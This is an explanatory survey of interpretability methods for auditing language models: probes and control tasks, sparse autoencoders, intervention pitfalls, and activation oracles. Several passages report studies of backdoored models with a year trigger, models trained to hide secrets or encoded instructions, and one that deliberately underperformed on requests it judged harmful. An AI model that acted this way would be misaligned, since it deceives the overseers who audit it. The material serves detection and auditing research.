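Trained features don't come with labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They can check the description by marking words in other passages and asking a model to use it to judge which marked words the feature was active at. A good score means the description predicts when the feature is active, but the label can still be slightly wrong. Bhalla and colleagues mention a feature labelled as references to coffee that sometimes responded to beans.

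Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could recover the true directions in artificial data, where those directions were known. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 possible directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common ones. This is a problem for auditors, who are often looking for something rare.

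### Checking how much the probe has learned by itself

A probe with enough capacity can learn to recognize individual words and memorize the right answer for each, so high accuracy on unseen examples does not show that the property is in the activation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe relies on memorizing labels. In their main experiment, probes read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo had no reason to represent these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones.

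| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have done nearly as well on random labels. In a task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on random ones.

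Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe could identify the word itself more easily from the first layer.

Other researchers have criticized the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, while a control task allows it only one label, so the control rewards pure memorization and bears little resemblance to natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the control task gave a misleading ranking. The paper's new probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other tests indicated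 the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces selectivity with a measure that combines a probe's accuracy with the effort needed to reach it, so a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simple probe can extract it.

Control tasks are still in use, and the best ones check for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a successful answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 on an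 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.26 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Information the task does not need

A selective probe can still find something that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately created this situation in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task.

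Probes recovered the tense of new sentences about as well from these networks as from networks trained on mixed tenses. For one type of network, the accuracies were 82.8% and 82.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's training and test data shared no words that signalled tense, so the probe could not have memorized the answers.

Most of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When networks of the same type were trained on the full data starting from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Auditors of large language models face a similar problem because these models go through several stages of training. In a model that screens loan applications, a probe may detect a user's nationality because earlier training on general text taught the model to represent it. Detecting it does not show that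 nationality affects the loan decision.

### Plausible features in untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. The paper argues that research on neural networks has a problem similar to that of a 2009 brain-scanning study. Researchers in that study showed photographs of people to a dead salmon and found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because they had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

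A random network still passes on information about its input. If a review contains "awful", the activations will differ from those for "wonderful", and the probe can learn the difference. The probe's accuracy is then evidence about the words in the review, not about what the model has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored how well the descriptions predicted when the features were active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored close to the trained ones. When they instead gave the trained model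 a new random vector every time a word appeared, the scores fell to about chance. The readable features therefore seem to depend on the regular structure of the text, which a random network can preserve.

The features did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In random networks, a typical feature responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as a feature for an abstract concept should. An auditor can check which tokens activate a feature. If a feature labelled "deception" is active only on the word "lie", it may reveal no more than a text search would.

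Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, the autoencoder's directions stayed at random starting values. In another, they could move only a little, and in a third, random values largely determined when each feature was active. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these restricted autoencoders nearly matched normal ones on standard tests. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well descriptions fit the features, compared with 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 on editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72.

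The version with limited movement is a weaker control than it may seem. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so each could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. Still, the results show that good scores on these tests don't establish that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

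### Othello-GPT and the choice of categories

A probe can also fail because its categories differ from the model's. The best-known example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. The model has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on normal games.

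The team then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with 26.7% on a random network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%, but on a random network they did hardly better than linear ones. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

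Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". The two players take turns and the model has to predict legal moves for both, so each prediction depends on whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels but never got above 75% with the old ones.

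To see why the labels matter so much, suppose the first number of an activation is 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and the second is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| Player to move | Disc | Activation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | (1, 1) | black |
| Black | yours | (−1, 1) | white |
| White | mine | (1, −1) | white |
| White | yours | (−1, −1) | black |

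A linear probe for "mine" only has to read the first number. But the colour depends on the product of the two numbers, and no straight line separates the black rows from the white ones. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it finds the colour even though the model may never represent colour directly. This would also explain the 75%, because a linear probe can detect empty tiles, which are about half of the total, and guessing the colour of the rest would be right half the time.

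Both teams tested their probes by editing activations. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe classified a disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.72 to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction. The nonlinear probe had therefore found information that the model used, but its categories had hidden how the model stored it.

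Some of the model's attention heads also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which supports the new labels. But the board representation does not explain all of the model's behavior. Late in the game, the model often identified the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the full board. It may have had a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty tiles are legal moves.

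*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that the model represents the board by player. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

When a nonlinear probe is much more accurate than a linear one, an auditor has reason to try other labels. For example, a model might track whether a claim agrees with the user instead of whether it is true. A nonlinear probe for truth could then do well by combining agreement with other information, and the auditor would not learn that the model tracks agreement.

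### Five tests for a probe or feature

Before relying on a direction from a probe or dictionary, an auditor can run these tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Repeat the procedure on a random network or with shuffled labels.
2. Try the readout on new kinds of data.
3. Remove the direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.
4. Add the direction, or swap it for another, and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.
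5. Repeat the third and fourth tests with random directions, making changes of the same size.

The first test can take several forms. A fully random network shows how much of the result comes from the input and the architecture, and one with trained word vectors but random layers shows how much comes from the words alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting a single block of layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training, to help show where and when the model learned something.

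The second test catches probes that rely on an accidental feature of their training data. If all the true statements in that data are short, a probe for truth may measure length instead. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a probe transferred well. The model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in this data, but the probe detected triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

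This does not show that the direction means "dangerous". The researchers suggest that triggered and normal activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Random directions would be a useful comparison here too. If some of them also scored close to 0.99, the questions about danger would have contributed little.

For the third test, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

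$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Removing the direction of the earlier probe weights (2, −1) changes the activation (2, 1) to (0.8, 1.6). The weighted sum is now zero, so the probe gives the same answer for every activation treated this way. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this kind of removal as a test of whether a model uses a property. A second probe can often find the same property along another direction, so the method repeatedly fits a new probe and removes its direction.

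Removing many directions can also damage the model in ways unrelated to the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares this repeated removal with two gentler methods. Its results for the language model BERT suggest that removing random directions does serious damage with the repeated method and almost none with the gentler ones. Without testing random directions, a researcher could mistake general damage for evidence that the model had used the property.

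If removing a representation of some information doesn't change the model's output, the model may still use that information. It may hold another copy, or a normally inactive component may take over, which researchers call the hydra effect.

The fourth test is more convincing when it checks an exact prediction. In Othello, each edit implied a particular set of legal moves. If an auditor adds a "deception" direction and the model's answers merely become strange, there are more possible explanations than if the model starts to hide one specific fact that it would otherwise have reported.

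### How an intervention can mislead

Even an exactly correct prediction can be right for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input. The network turns the input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third number. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

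Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. The activation is (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. The researcher replaces only the part of the first activation that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part of the second. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. The edit has the predicted effect, but it works by changing the second number from 0 to 2, and the network never uses that number on normal inputs.

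Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2. The model was given sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it had to answer "Mary". They copied in activations from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, to make the model prefer "John". Copying all the activations of one MLP layer strengthened the preference for "Mary" by 8%. Copying only the part along a single direction they had trained for this purpose in that layer weakened the preference by 46.7%. When they left out the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%.

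A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now favoured "John". Without the ignored part, the reduction was 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues also had other evidence that the model used this direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) made two main objections in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The first was that the check would also reject the correct direction in the small network. The third number alone carries the signal, but its direction (0, 0, 1) contains a part that the output ignores. Without that part, the edit from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8.

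This result depends on the vector's length. Removing the ignored part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it to length 1, as is normally done before copying along a direction. With rescaling, the activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2×1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the correct direction passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) would pass in the same way. The example does not settle the dispute, because the small network has only one output and the check cannot distinguish the two directions.

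The second objection is that in GPT-2 the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how much the model's preference between answers changes, because several components often contribute to one answer, and three effects of this size together would be enough to change it. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because the network really does respond this way. But for an auditor, how a network can respond to an edit and how it normally works are separate questions.

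*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general test. It starts from published results in which copying one trained direction often changes the output more than copying the whole activation that contains it. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, a whole effect of −8% and a part effect of 46.7% would mean that the rest of the layer contributed about −55%.

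The cause is largely how researchers train these directions. The usual method, distributed alignment search, rewards a direction for pushing the output towards the desired answer, even beyond the effect that the model itself would produce. On film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that such directions, applied just before the output, had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the whole input, depending on the model. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the directions came close to it on fourteen models. Directions from the standard training also had effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

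An auditor can compare the effect of a direction trained to change the model's output with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. If the direction has a larger effect, the excess is not evidence that it matches the concept better. Training an ordinary probe never involves changing the model's output, so the resulting direction has not been trained to pass an intervention test, though it can still fail one.

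### Lenses, probes and dictionaries in one benchmark

Bhalla and colleagues compared several readouts by how well they can change a model's output. Each readout uses a dictionary to turn an activation into readable features, as described earlier. The researchers raised one feature, such as "coffee", converted the features back into an activation, and let the model continue. For the lenses, they did this conversion with an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix. For probes, they only had to add the probe's direction to the activation.

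Researchers edited models' internal states to make them write about ten simple topics, including chess, snow and yoga. They used 210 open-ended prompts and four models, from GPT-2 to Llama3-8b. An edit succeeded if the topic appeared in the text, and another language model rated whether the text was still coherent. Edits made with the logit lens and the tuned lens succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, while keeping the text nearly as coherent as usual. Edits made with probes and sparse autoencoders had to be larger and did worse, although every probe had classified its test data with 100% accuracy. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

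Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weaker results of probes to accidental patterns in their training data, and those of autoencoders to inaccurate feature labels. The test also favors the lenses, because a lens feature is a token's score and the benchmark checks whether that word appears. No method did well across models on religious references, gendered language or French, and the logit lens could not be applied to French because no short list of tokens represents the language.

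Edits from autoencoders were also nearly at right angles to those from the lenses, even when both worked, and somewhat closer in direction to those from probes. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that lenses mostly capture the model's upcoming output, while probes and autoencoders capture more of its input. A probe may therefore be a good detector even if it steers badly.

### Uses in safety work

Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to check whether a model encodes sensitive information, to decide which cases to examine more closely, and to suggest explanations to test. They advise against using a probe's result to judge whether a model is safe. Low accuracy does not show that a property is absent, because the probe may be too simple or, as in Othello, use the wrong labels.

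Using a probe to monitor a model requires less evidence than using it to explain the model's behavior. A probe that reliably raises an alarm before the model does something harmful is useful even if the model does not use the direction the probe reads. The probe could still stop working when the model is trained further or given a new kind of input, so it needs regular tests on fresh examples.

Sparse autoencoders are most useful when an auditor does not know what to look for. One approach is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning:

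1. Train an autoencoder on the original model.
2. Run both models on the same prompts and find the features that are more active in the fine-tuned one.
3. Raise or lower each of these features and see whether the unwanted behaviour changes.

Barez and colleagues report that researchers have used this method to identify features responsible for misaligned behaviour. The third step matters because fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing concept, which the dictionary may then represent as a new feature. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once, have produced false findings of this kind.

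Dictionaries also vary with their random starting values, as Korznikov and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. An auditor can train a second dictionary from a different start and give priority to features that appear in both. This filters out some features that arose by chance in training, but two dictionaries trained on the same text can still miss the same rare concept. Auditing games, in which one team hides a trait in a model and another tries to find it, measure how often such misses matter.

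## Training a model to answer questions about activations

A probe detects only what its training labels specify, and someone has to label a dictionary's features before an auditor can read them. An activation oracle is more flexible because an auditor can ask it questions about an activation in ordinary language, such as "What is this model trying to do?" The oracle is fine-tuned to interpret middle-layer activations, while SelfIE and Patchscopes use a model that has not been trained for this task. But fine-tuning does not guarantee that the oracle's answer comes from the activation.

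### How researchers train an oracle

Training requires activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers already know. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, created such pairs in four steps:

1. Put an instruction in front of a conversation, for example to talk like a pirate.
2. Run the subject model on the result and save its activations.
3. Have another language model write questions and answers about the instruction, such as what tone the assistant takes.
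4. Fine-tune a copy of the subject model to give these answers when it receives the activations.

Barez and colleagues list generalization to new material among the method's difficulties. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this in December 2025 by training on more varied data. They kept the LatentQA questions and turned seven sets of labelled texts into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this statement true?" They also added a task that can use any text because it needs no labels. The oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to write the tokens that came before or after them. This task supplied about 600,000 of the million training examples.

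The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length. Suppose the oracle's vector is (3, 4), with length 5, and the activation is (0, 20), with length 20. The formula shortens the activation to (0, 5) and adds it, giving (3, 9). The oracle receives only the activation's direction, so the same oracle can read activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjustment.

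Training an oracle took 10 hours on an H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. An auditor can then use the same oracle to answer many questions about the subject model and fine-tuned versions of it.

### What the first oracles could do

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with secrets that never appeared in the text. In one test, the subject models gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a Llama model followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle described the instructions correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. The oracles also did at least as well as the best text-only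 methods on two of the three secret-keeping tests.

They then gave the oracles the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad financial, medical or sports advice. The oracles did about as well as a method designed for such comparisons, although they had never been trained on differences. Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, meaning they identified the topic of the bad advice but did not detect that something was wrong with the model.

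More varied training helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. With 400,000 examples each, an oracle trained on all three kinds of data did better on most tests than one trained without the task of predicting nearby text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) made four changes to the recipe:

- New questions replaced the LatentQA ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the subject model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations.
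- For the task of predicting nearby text, the subject model's own reasoning replaced text from the web.
- The oracle received activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one.
- The researchers doubled the strength of the inserted activations.

On the paper's own tests, where chance is 0, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. A separate score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Invented details became more common at first because the new questions encouraged more specific claims, but the later changes reduced them.

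The paper describes a marginal gain in ability and a substantial gain in ease of use. Oracles with extra training on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. An auditor with labelled data and one fixed question may therefore do just as well with a probe.

### Answering from the text or from memory

An oracle can answer correctly without learning anything about the subject model except what text that model was reading. It may reconstruct the text from the activations and use it to answer, which researchers call text inversion. More than half of Karvonen and colleagues' training examples reward a closely related skill. The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge.

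*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested both possibilities by looking for privileged information, which a model's inputs and outputs do not reveal. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B as the subject model, and either Patchscopes or a copy of Llama trained on LatentQA as the reader.

The first experiment used questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. The trained reader answered 64% correctly when given the activations. An ordinary copy of Llama given the text instead did equally well, so the result does not establish whether the reader had learned anything from the activations that could not be inferred from the text.

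In the second experiment, the researchers trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 64%. The activations therefore contained enough of the text to answer the questions. The trained reader could have worked the same way, by reconstructing the text and answering from it, but the experiment does not prove that it did.

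In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the subject model on facts that the reader had not been trained on. The facts came from biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so the reader could guess a person's country from their name. The second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used made-up names and attributes. The table shows how often each model gave the right country.

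| What the subject model had learned | Ordinary model with the text | Trained reader with the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 3% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The trained reader did well only when it could guess the answers. When it received activations from the subject model that had learned shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. The reader's lead in the first row may come partly from its shorter answers, because the test counted only the first 20 tokens.

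The researchers then trained the reader on made-up people too. Its accuracy rose to between 15% and 33%, depending on the attribute. Shared knowledge may have helped it interpret the activations, or it may simply have been recalling its own training. To find out, they gave it activations from a Llama model that had never learned about these people. It should have scored zero, but it scored between 12% and 45%. Some of this may have been lucky guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the values must have come from the reader.

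### Evidence that oracles do read activations

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes, using their more broadly trained oracles. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with all three kinds of data. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, although the amount of training made no clear difference there. The oracles had never learned the facts, which suggests they got some from the activations. But training also teaches an oracle to answer in the expected form, so the untrained model is not a perfect comparison.

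The results on secret words are stronger evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on 20 words. Without activations, an oracle's input is identical for every word, so it could name the right word at most 5% of the time. With activations, the oracles named the right word 22% to 43% of the time.

Models fine-tuned to keep a secret may be unusually easy to read. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) weakly steered a model towards talking like a pirate. The model's reply still looked normal, but the oracle's answer mentioned the sea and a longing for adventure. Fine-tuning may similarly add a strong, constant signal to a model's activations, which would make the secret easier to find than a passing doubt in an ordinary conversation.

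The same researchers looked for such a passing state. They gave Qwen 3 32B 25 pairs of puzzles, with one puzzle in each pair complete and the other missing a necessary fact. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning on the complete puzzles and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle then read the activations at these phrases, which had the same words whether the puzzle was complete or incomplete.

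In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete puzzles, and it never correctly named the missing fact. The activations at these phrases may not have contained the difference between the versions, and the researchers could have used a probe to check whether they did. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that the new recipe significantly improves results on a test of the same kind, with identical words in different contexts.

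### A control with three conditions

An auditor can combine these ideas into a simple control. Suppose a shop has fine-tuned a chatbot, and the auditor suspects that it secretly favours a company called Acme. In one conversation, a user asks about running shoes and the chatbot gives general advice. The auditor asks, "Which company does the model want to promote?" under three conditions:

1. The oracle receives the chatbot's activations.
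2. An ordinary model receives the text of the conversation.
3. The oracle receives mismatched activations, here from the original model before fine-tuning, on the same text.

The table shows three possible results when the oracle answers "Acme" in the first condition.

| Oracle with the activations | Ordinary model with the text | Oracle with mismatched activations | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
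| Acme | Acme | none | The text may be enough to answer |
| Acme | none | Acme | The oracle is probably guessing |
| Acme | none | none | The answer depends on the chatbot's activations |

Only the last row is good evidence that the oracle found something privileged. A single conversation could give this result by chance, so the auditor should repeat the test on many conversations and compare how often "Acme" appears in each condition. If the original model is unavailable, the auditor can take the mismatched activations from another conversation, preferably at positions with the same words.

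Fine-tuning can make an oracle more likely to reveal information than the model it started from, so comparing the two does not fairly test whether the activations help. Jakkli and colleagues asked Qwen's oracle whether Qwen was hiding information about three topics censored in China. The oracle detected the censorship in 5 of 9 cases with Qwen's activations and in 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen given the text detected it in 5 of 9. A better comparison is a model with the same training as the oracle that receives the text instead of the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* mentions an early trial of this comparison in which the two performed about equally, but the researchers do not consider it strong evidence.

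An oracle can still be useful if its result falls in the first row. A copy of the subject model that reads the text can compute much the same activations, so it may reach the same answer in a similar way. The oracle can also show which layer and position contain the information. But if the auditor only wants to know whether a conversation is suspicious, reading the text takes less work.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools for reading activations help AI agents predict if a given change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Some agents had only the transcript, and others could also consult an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which the transcript already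 showed, but almost never indicated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. The researchers recommend that audits state which findings a reader could have made from the transcript alone.

### Vague answers, leading questions and invented details

Some answers are too general to check. Jakkli and colleagues questioned an oracle at 77 points in Qwen's reasoning about mathematics, physics and logic, and 49.4% of the answers were generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which could be true of almost any mathematics problem. An auditor who already suspects a problem can mistake such an answer for a finding. The auditor can ask for a detail that could turn out to be false, such as which step the model doubts.

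But asking the oracle for details makes it more likely to invent them. During a problem about arranging plates, it reported that the model was considering the letters in "BANANA". During one about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, it mentioned eggs laid by two hens. These errors are easy to notice by comparing the reports with the problems, but an invented motive would be much harder to catch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similar problems with oracles they trained at Anthropic. In one test, a model deliberately gave poor answers to requests it considered harmful, including one about bypassing electronic locks. When asked why, the oracle gave an unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers trained these oracles on a single set of questions, which probably made such errors more common.

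Scores in their trials also shifted by about 10 percentage points in either direction when they reworded a question. One version asked why the assistant had answered as it did, while another suggested a possible answer by asking whether it had done so out of ethical concern. A natural language autoencoder receives no question, so it gets no such hint, which is one reason Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to its unprompted statements. An auditor who uses an oracle can ask neutral questions first and also ask some questions that suggest an answer known to be false.

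Oracles built from Qwen also often answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. In one test, an oracle had to detect from activations whether a model was flattering the user. Its written answers were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But when *Building Better Activation Oracles* compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead, the AUROC was 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues got no more than 0.60 on a similar task with only 20 prompts, so the choice of score may not explain the whole difference.

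Giving the oracle more activations also helps. On questions about why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, its average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when the oracle received the last 50 activations instead of only the last one. With about 20 activations, the oracle matched an ordinary Qwen model that read the full text, and with 50 it did better.

### Estimating how far to trust an answer

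Training does not teach an oracle to express doubt. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways to measure an oracle's confidence in the secret word. The table gives the range across their four oracles. AUROC measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence | Right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A number that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
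| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities over a list of 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence number that an oracle writes with its answer is useless, and one oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Agreement among repeated samples is a much better measure. If 16 of 20 samples give the same word, the confidence is 80%. An auditor can bring this figure closer to the real accuracy by adjusting the sampling temperature, and five secrets with known answers are enough to do so.

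A list of candidates helps because an oracle that answers freely often gives a generic word such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of the cases where its free answer was wrong, the oracle still ranked the right word first on the list, so it had information that its free answer did not show. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list, and would have to rely on agreement to decide which answers to check first.

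In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, single answers about the secret word were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

Agreement between an oracle's samples cannot reveal an error that the oracle makes every time. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle which number Qwen was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem. It kept answering "10" or "12", even when the right answer was −8,369. Many samples could agree on such an answer, but giving the oracle activations from a different problem would expose the error, because the oracle would still give the same number.

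### Blind spots in a copy of the subject model

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle built from the subject model can become worse at naming a concept that was constantly present in the activations used for training, though it can often still name others. Probes could still find the concept inside the oracle, so the information reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer.

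In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same problem with habits. An oracle built from a model with a strong preference for Italian food usually missed that preference in related models. An oracle built from a model fixated on submarines could detect the food preference but had trouble detecting the submarine fixation.

They suggest that an oracle learns to ignore whatever never affects the right answer in training. Suppose the first number of an activation represents the topic of a text, and the second represents a preference for Italian food. In a model with the preference, the second number might be about 3 on every text. The training questions are about the text, so the oracle learns to use the first number and ignore the second. In a model without the preference, the second number is usually 0. An oracle trained on that model has not learned to ignore a 3, so it can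 report one that appears in another model.

An oracle built from a copy of the subject model can share that model's blind spots, as a native readout can, and it can also invent claims, as other trained decoders can. A single answer could omit one of the model's real preferences and describe another that it doesn't have. The knowledge shared by the two models also makes correct answers harder to interpret. Qwen's oracle already contained information about the censored events, so it could have described what Qwen was withholding without finding it in the activations.

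*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that a reader built from an unrelated model was much less accurate than one built from the model being read. A Ministral model trained to read Llama's activations had an accuracy between 0% and 20% on the six kinds of factual question, while a reader built from Llama itself scored between 41% and 84%.

An earlier version of the subject model, from before it acquired the unwanted trait, is a better starting point for an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues built each oracle from the original model and used it on fine-tuned versions, so their tests already had this advantage. But if a trait arises during the first stage of training, or gradually over several stages, there may be no earlier version without it. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also report how well an oracle works when built from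 the exact model under audit.

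## Training a model to describe activations and rebuild them from the description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two models. The first describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match. Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA doesn't require an auditor to know what to ask.

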